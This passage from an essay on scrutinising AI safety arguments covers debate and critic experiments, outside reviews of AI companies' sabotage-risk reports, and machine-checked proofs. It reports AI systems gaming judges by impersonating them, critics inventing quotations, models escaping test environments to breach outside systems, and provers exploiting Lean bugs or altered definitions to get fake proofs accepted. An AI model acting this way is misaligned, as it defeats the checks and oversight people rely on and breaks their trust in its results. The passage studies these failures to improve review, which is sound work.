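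On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the judge two independent defenders of a solution instead of one. This took about as much computing power as adding a critic but did not produce the same gain. An author choosing between another sympathetic reader and a hostile one should probably pick the hostile one.

### Human judges and panels

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

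In the debate experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people), a statistically significant improvement. In the experiment with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group had started below the 50% that guessing would give, though, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The debate experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that debate moved people away from false beliefs, but weak evidence that it made them reliable judges.

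When Carro and colleagues took a confidence-weighted vote among people who had read the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also formed panels of three copies of one model and instructed some members to start with a false belief. A lone member with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion improved accuracy on panels of seven judges drawn from five models. A human committee may behave differently, but an organiser can easily guard against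 members abandoning correct answers by recording each member's verdict before they talk.

### Critics trained to win

Critics in most of these experiments had little to gain from a bad objection. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that could gain from one. At Google DeepMind, they trained an AI model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding solutions whose final answers a weaker model judged correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

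Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. It inserted text impersonating the judge into about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and later into almost all of them. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

Adding a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost, largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training rewarded only answers that were actually correct. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic and declined without one. The decline matters in a field where the right answers are unknown, because researchers there couldn't tell when to stop training.

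The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because only a successful attack earned a reward. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number should be real or complex. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed.

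In early trials with no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long texts, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training without such limits would probably lead to hacking the judge by default, but they admit that a short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Letting the solver reply also helped when the judge was weak, raising the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it reached under the stronger judge. Rebuttals made no difference in the experiment where critics had not been trained to win, so an author's reply is probably worth more when the critic has learned to bluff.

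The same could happen with human critics. If a company pays its red team for each objection that managers accept, and the managers can't tell a sound objection from a merely clever one, the company is rewarding persuasion. The payment should depend on a check by someone who can follow the argument or, better still, on a demonstration that anyone can repeat.

### When an attack works

An attack exposes a flaw only if the critic can find it, somebody can demonstrate it, and the judge can recognise the demonstration. The numerical search that refuted the resampling theorem met all three conditions because it produced specific probabilities that the theorem's authors could check. In obfuscated arguments, nobody can demonstrate the flaw. The gpt-oss critic failed to find flaws because it was no better at checking than the judge, and the weakened judge in the mathematics experiment could not recognise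 a bluff.

The process catches a flawed argument only if the critic finds the flaw and the judge accepts the objection, so their success rates multiply. Suppose a critic finds 80% of fatal flaws and the judge accepts 70% of valid objections. The process then catches 56% of flawed arguments, and 44% survive. If the judge wrongly upholds an objection to one sound argument in ten, 90% of sound arguments survive. A sound argument is therefore about twice as likely to survive as a flawed one (0.9 / 0.44), so survival would raise a 50% belief that an argument is sound to 67%.

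With a perfect critic and the same judge, 30% of flawed arguments would still survive, and survival would raise the belief that an argument is sound to 75%. With the original critic and a judge who recognised every valid objection, only 20% would survive, and the belief would rise to 82%. An organiser with a limited budget might therefore gain more from improving the judge than the critic. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI safety arguments.

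A critic who is sure that something is wrong with an argument but can't find the error can still ask the author for a shorter version, which would have fewer places for an error to go unnoticed. The critic could also ask for a second argument that reaches the same conclusion without relying on the same steps.

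## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety reports

Little depended on the verdicts in those experiments, but in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, people rely on safety cases to decide whether a plant or vehicle may operate. A safety case starts from a claim, for example that an aircraft is safe enough to fly in a particular environment. Its writers divide this into smaller claims, often one for each hazard, and support them with evidence such as test results and maintenance records. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and an independent adviser may check it.

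### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe, in a 2017 speech to engineers titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no fire protection.

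BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors, and says it missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems substantially responsible and gave QinetiQ a share of the blame. Someone who knew only that the aircraft had a safety case and an independent adviser would have had no warning of these problems.

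Haddon-Cave points out that the Nimrod safety case was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. In November 2004, while work on the case continued, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which he thinks should have been a "wake up call". An adviser who read only the safety case might not have heard of the rupture, but would have learned of it by asking for the fleet's recent incidents.

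Haddon-Cave also criticised what he called "paper safety", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. He wanted shorter documents that people could easily understand.

### Fallacies and confirmation bias

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three safety cases from industry and described the frequency of logical fallacies in them as significant. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate for other industries.

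People who write safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Their task is to show that a system is safe, so they have a reason to look for signs of safety and stop when they have enough. A reviewer who reads only the finished document sees only the evidence they found this way.

### METR's first review of a sabotage report

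In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in the report that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions (ones that serve goals the developer did not intend) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on LessWrong, described the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

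The report covered nine ways this could happen, including a model secretly doing poor work on safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that each added little risk, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

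METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. The reviewers read the unredacted report and an internal review by Anthropic staff. They also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, such as that it had not trained the model to conceal a capability and was not withholding anything essential. They planned to compare its answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen the answers, but by publication they had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

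The checklist exposed a mistake about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, making its reasoning look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers could not have found the mistake just by reading the report carefully, because it depended on records that only Anthropic had.

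An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the published version has three significant and nine minor issues. METR still thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide simple misaligned reasoning by not writing it down, and that it might recognise tests and behave well in them, which would make the tests less informative. But METR agreed that the risk was low, because the model's abilities were limited.

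### Agreement with a conclusion but not its support

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion, but its separate verdicts on 15 claims included doubts that this overall agreement does not show. METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims and was uncertain about the other, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also found significant problems in the reasoning for eight of the 15.

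METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. The reviewers' agreement therefore supports leaving the model in use more strongly than it supports the original decision to release it.

One of METR's objections shows how confirmation bias could enter a safety report. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members believed the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic did not question the other 11 again, it could have corrected mistaken answers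 of "yes" but not of "no".

METR found a similar error when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. This error also made the model look safer.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. It had already dropped or downgraded others because of Anthropic's private explanations. For example, Anthropic said that its test of how well a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

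### A disputed threshold

The dispute with the clearest practical consequences was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its internal AI development and make its models harder to steal. If the company underestimated the speed-up, those protections could come too late.

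In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

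That estimate does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August, because it is for a later date and its range includes speeds well below the threshold. But it shows why the reviewers' answers to separate questions matter. Someone could accept that the risk was low and still think Anthropic should already have had the extra protections in place.

### The breaches of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the test environments should have been sealed off, but the models reached the open internet. These incidents do not necessarily show that METR was wrong to agree that the risk of sabotage was very low.

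But the Anthropic conclusion that METR endorsed was about actions that contribute to a catastrophe, and these breaches were not catastrophic. METR's sabotage reviews also concerned Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, while Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had carried out the breaches. However, METR mostly agreed that Anthropic's conclusion extended to sufficiently similar models, which may have included Opus 4.7.

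The breaches are more relevant to the supporting claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6's limited abilities and the company's security and monitoring would make it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. A test environment with an unintended route to the internet is a security failure. Neither sabotage report included a break-in caused by a faulty test among its pathways, and METR's reviews did not raise the possibility. Such an accident was arguably outside the scope of reports about sabotage, but omissions are also the errors reviewers find hardest to spot.

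An accident can change how much to trust an expert who gave it a low probability, though it doesn't refute the estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident this year at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10, and a reader trusts them equally. If the accident happens, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the second expert. METR's reviews don't give a number for "very low", so they are much harder to test this way.

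METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The incident differed somewhat from the danger METR had described, because OpenAI had started the test itself, but it makes METR's warning look more credible.

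Anthropic's own rating of misalignment risk also changed, from "very low" for Opus 5 in July to "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. The ratings describe different models, so the later one does not show that the earlier one was wrong. The later rating also does not contradict METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5, which did not assess alignment. METR (2026) says it examined only how far the model might speed up AI research and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

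### Time, secrecy and money

METR's working conditions varied a great deal between these projects.

| Subject and year | Time | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Reviewed the text but made no changes |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, 2026 | Two weeks to a first draft | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor issue |
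| Opus 5.5 and AI research, 2026 | Ten business days of model access | The model, which METR tested on five tasks | Could review and edit the text |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, 2026 | 11 weeks | Internal test scores, training data and staff interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto is less harmful if the public knows a review is under way. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. But a possible veto can make reviewers write more cautiously, and readers can't see what they toned down.

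Redactions are a harder problem, because they protect legitimate secrets. Anthropic said the cuts it made to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and no outsider can check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right choice.

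Money is a smaller problem for METR than for some other evaluators because METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It still needs the companies' goodwill, since a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Companies also influence what reviewers look at. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

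Even when a model has been tested independently, reviewers still need to examine whether the safety argument applies to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Such evaluators could watch a model's training and question the people responsible instead of waiting for a finished report, which should make it easier to find what a safety report leaves out.

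Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content. These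 terms are clearly better than those of the Opus 4.6 review.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but it needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but its findings would be more convincing if it had less business with Anthropic at stake.

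OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms fall far short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey, but its initial task is to look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

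Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them what to look for. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to volunteer what a safety report omits.

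Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which would tell readers where evidence is missing but not what it is.

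## Formal verification: what a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

METR's reviewers had to take Anthropic's word for much of what they knew about its models. With a machine-checked proof, anyone can run the check again instead of trusting the author. Lean's standard checker takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, according to the test results on Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "official"*.

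People who write Lean proofs seldom spell out every logical step. They give commands such as "simplify this" or "finish by arithmetic", and programs inside Lean work out the details. The kernel then checks the complete proof against the rules of logic. The programs that search for proofs can therefore be experimental or unreliable, and an AI model can make many wrong guesses, without causing an invalid proof to be accepted.

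Lean treats every statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of object. The number 3 has the type Nat, the whole numbers from zero up. A proof that 3 is at least 0 has the type 0 ≤ 3. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

### A proof that proves too little

Suppose a firm gives its AI agent a daily budget of messages and wants to prove that the agent never exceeds it. Someone writes this in Lean:

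```lean
def safe (budget sent : Nat) : Prop :=
  0 ≤ budget - sent

theorem always_safe (budget sent : Nat) : safe budget sent :=
  Nat.zero_le (budget - sent)
```

The first two lines define a day as safe if the budget minus the number of messages sent is at least zero. The other two state and prove that every day is safe, whatever the numbers. The proof applies a library theorem, Nat.zero_le, which states that every whole number is at least zero, to the difference. The kernel accepts the proof after confirming that the difference is a whole number, that the theorem applies to it, and that the result matches the definition of "safe".

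This is false of real budgets, since an agent with a budget of 10 could send 1,000 messages. Lean accepts the proof because subtraction in Nat stops at zero, so 10 − 1,000 is 0. With Int, the type that includes negative numbers, the theorem would have been false and impossible to prove.

A reader can skip the last line, because the kernel has checked it, but has to read the theorem's statement and the definition of "safe", and know how subtraction works in Nat. The reader also has to check the axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. An author can declare anything an axiom, including the theorem itself. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. The budget theorem uses none, so the list would give no warning.

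### Errors that formalisation has exposed

Anyone translating an argument into Lean has to supply every step, and sometimes a step turns out to be impossible. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result to a library of formal physics. The result came from a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, that has two Higgs doublets instead of one. The paper gave a test for whether the energy in such a theory has a lower limit. Without that limit, the theory is unstable.

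Tooby-Smith chose this paper because it was a standard reference, was already quite mathematical, and seemed unlikely to be wrong. He expected a routine check. Instead he found that some unstable theories pass the test, and verified an example in Lean. In the twenty years since the paper's publication, nothing in the literature had suggested a problem.

The test fails in borderline cases between stable and unstable. A simplified example shows how a test that checks one direction at a time can go wrong in such cases. Suppose the fields can vary in many directions, labelled by a number x from 0 to 1, and the energy at distance K in direction x is x³K² − xK. In the direction x = 0, the energy is always zero. In every other direction, the first term eventually outgrows the second, so the energy has a lowest value, −1/(4x). But that value is −2.5 when x is 0.1 and −25 when x is 0.01, and it keeps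 falling without limit as x approaches 0, so no single lower limit holds for all directions. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition requires a single constant that works for every direction.

He expects little damage to later results, because many authors consider only the part of the energy that the error doesn't affect. To his knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper by formalising it. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalise, so he worries that there may be many more such errors. One paper can't support an estimate of the error rate, but this case is better evidence than most famous errors, because he chose the paper for its reliability and didn't suspect a fault.

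In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang found that a widely cited theorem about actor-critic learning is false in the form people usually repeat. In actor-critic learning, one part of a system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Neuroscientists use such algorithms to model how the brain works out which past actions earned a reward, and they cite mathematical theorems guaranteeing that the learning eventually settles down. The usual version of this theorem omits an assumption that certain quantities stay within bounds, and without it the learning can diverge. Safety arguments that cite a theorem second-hand can go wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who recognises the theorem's name may not look up its conditions.

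Yang's results also show that machine-checked theorems can differ in how much they leave a reader to check. Twelve of the theorems have complete proofs, but two others depend on axioms that Yang documents and proves in a companion library, so a reader has to trust or check that library as well.

Formalising an argument can expose gaps as well as false theorems. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised a large part of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on a sample will do on new data. People planned the proofs, and an AI agent wrote most of the roughly 30,000 lines of Lean during about 500 hours of supervised work. The work exposed assumptions and steps that standard textbooks leave out. For example, textbooks often skip the argument that extends a result from very smooth functions to a wider class, because it is complicated, but the Lean proof would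 not check without it.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what its author meant, or what the world is like. A false statement at least delays the work, because nobody can finish its proof. An easily proved statement that has this gap causes more trouble, because the kernel accepts its proof and people continue without noticing the error.

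AI systems exploit this gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 project in which a group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In the earlier example, an agent that can't prove that every day is safe can change the meaning of "safe". The list of axioms doesn't reveal this, because the shortcut changes what the theorem means but not the logic. The list does reveal a cruder trick, which is to use a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs for this reason.

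*FVSpec* (2026), a set of Lean problems taken from tests of real software, calls such tricks "changing the question". Besides extra axioms, it mentions weakened hypotheses and exploiting faults in Lean. Its scoring reports extra axioms for human reviewers to follow up, but does not automatically fail a proof that uses them.

People also write wrong formal statements by accident. Researchers measure AI theorem provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks of 13 versions of five popular benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, which produced 4,833 warnings. About 400 of the warnings have a machine-checkable certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. These figures don't give an error rate, because several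 versions overlap and some of the warnings without certificates are false alarms.

One of the faulty problems concerned the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It gave the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the left side of the original equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. The mistake was already in the English version, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have kept it.

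Errors in a theorem's formal statement can raise or lower a prover's score, because a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is trivial to prove and one that lacks a necessary hypothesis may be impossible to prove.

Careful review reduces mistakes in formal statements but doesn't eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, mathematicians formalised 50 statements by hand and reviewed them, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has merged 511 corrections of such mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compared Lean statements with 227 textbook originals and had human judges decide whether the meanings matched. The majority of the judges accepted at least three statements that a check in Lean showed to be wrong. An automated review that began with an AI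 model missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed.

Most of the doubt about a machine-checked theorem concerns its statement. Suppose one such theorem in ten differs from the intended claim in a way that matters, and one in a million has an invalid proof that the checker's kernel wrongly accepts. A second reader who catches half of the mismatches would cut the risk of being misled from 10% to 5%, while a perfect kernel would cut it by only one in a million. These rates are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands before perfecting the kernel reduced the risk more than the second reader did.

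### How much there is to read

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, wrote a program that lists what a person has to read to know what a theorem means. It leaves out anything that only a proof uses, because the kernel has checked that. It keeps whatever the statement or a definition relies on, directly or through other definitions. (It takes Mathlib for granted, and it counts items, which is only a rough guide to reading time.)

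Lennart Carleson's theorem on Fourier series depends on 1,963 items in its formal project, but only five of them affect its meaning. For theorems about a cryptographic signature scheme, the program could rule out only 27% of the items on average as irrelevant to a theorem's meaning, because much of that project consists of definitions.

A formal argument about AI safety would probably resemble the signature scheme more closely. Mathematicians already agree on what a prime number is, but someone formalising a claim about an AI agent has to define "agent", "harm" and "oversight", and readers have to check each definition.

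Even in mathematics, human review of a proof can take longer than finding it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* appeared later that month. Part of their task was to check that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

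### Faults in the checkers

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a false statement. One is enough in principle to make a system worthless, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean has had soundness bugs, and the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions them in Isabelle "among many other proof assistants". *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean, describes soundness bugs as rare. They tend to occur where the developer never thought something could go wrong, so ordinary tests miss them.

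In the summer of 2026, people with access to strong AI models found several bugs in Lean within a few weeks. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, announced the fix on 22 July. That bug posed no new danger, because only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use it, and such programs already had simpler ways to cheat. It did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted people or machines. Comparator extracts the finished proof from an isolated environment and compares its statement and axioms with a trusted copy.

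The next bug did affect Comparator. It came to light through a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

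skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post, quotes the official account of what had happened. Three days after the publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. The kernel had left out a check on one complicated kind of definition. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not have run into the problem, because another part of Lean performs the check before anything reaches the kernel.

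The disproof got past both checkers only because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check that nanoda did perform, but the version of nanoda that accepted the disproof had a bug of its own. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

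A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that lean4lean's developers derived it directly from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of the same mistakes. Its approval would have added no assurance here.

Two checkers built by different people protect very well against honest mistakes. If each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a hundred million. That calculation doesn't apply when someone is looking for a file that passes both and can keep trying until one does. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who may receive malicious proofs keep both checkers, Lean and nanoda, up to date.

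The search that followed turned up three more soundness bugs, one of which affected Comparator, and a possible fourth. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists them along with several precautionary changes. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) tightened the kernel's rules again on 21 August. Lean Kernel Arena now runs many checkers on a shared set of tests, including 97 files that a correct checker must reject, and the official kernel rejects them all. These tests guard against known bugs but can't be written for bugs nobody has thought of.

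AI provers can exploit such faults without anyone asking them to. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a theorem in the normal way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to find and exploit any loophole that increases the reward.

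### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods and identify themselves as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would go undetected. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, sets out the terms. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts or publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it, and nobody discovers the flaw for 48 hours. The flaw may be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

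Max argues that AI companies have an incentive to train models to prove theorems because a computer can mark the answers. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He thinks cheating could get past experts because models are improving quickly and people are bad at spotting what code really does. He also draws on his work in computer security, where attackers have broken assumptions that nobody thought to question.

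His larger worry is that a model that learned in training to defeat both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably deceive people about things other than mathematics.

Thomas, who writes and reviews the kind of Lean code that such tricks would need, accepts most of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he thinks experts could detect the exploits once they became suspicious. Lean lets its users write programs that inspect every stage of a proof, so to escape detection, a trick that fools the kernel also has to look normal under all these inspections. In the Collatz disproof, writing the faulty definition back out as ordinary source code produces an error. The code needed for such tricks also tends to be conspicuous, and a text search often finds it. A proof that passes Comparator also leaves behind a data file that experts can examine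 safely because it cannot run anything.

Thomas worries most about the volume of code. An AI system can write 100 million lines, and a small trick is much harder to find in a very large file.

Thomas seems to have the better case on kernel bugs. Three days passed between the Collatz disproof and the bug report, but Max himself says that anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was cheating. The disproof was partly a publicity stunt for Kumar's company, which uses a formally verified checker. Max's argument is probably strongest for subtle misstatements, which Thomas admits his analysis covers only lightly. An error rate of 11 in 50 is not reassuring, since mathematicians had already reviewed those statements. But experts would read the statement of a sensational claim far more suspiciously than that of a routine one.

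The terms also favour Thomas, because Max would lose if a proof were false but nobody found the flaw within the year. A win for Max would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, while a win for Thomas would be weaker evidence against one.

The two agree that, in the meantime, people should treat definitions in formal projects with the suspicion that mathematicians reserve for new axioms, and that funders should pay the people who maintain proof assistants.

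### A checked theorem about an imaginary judge

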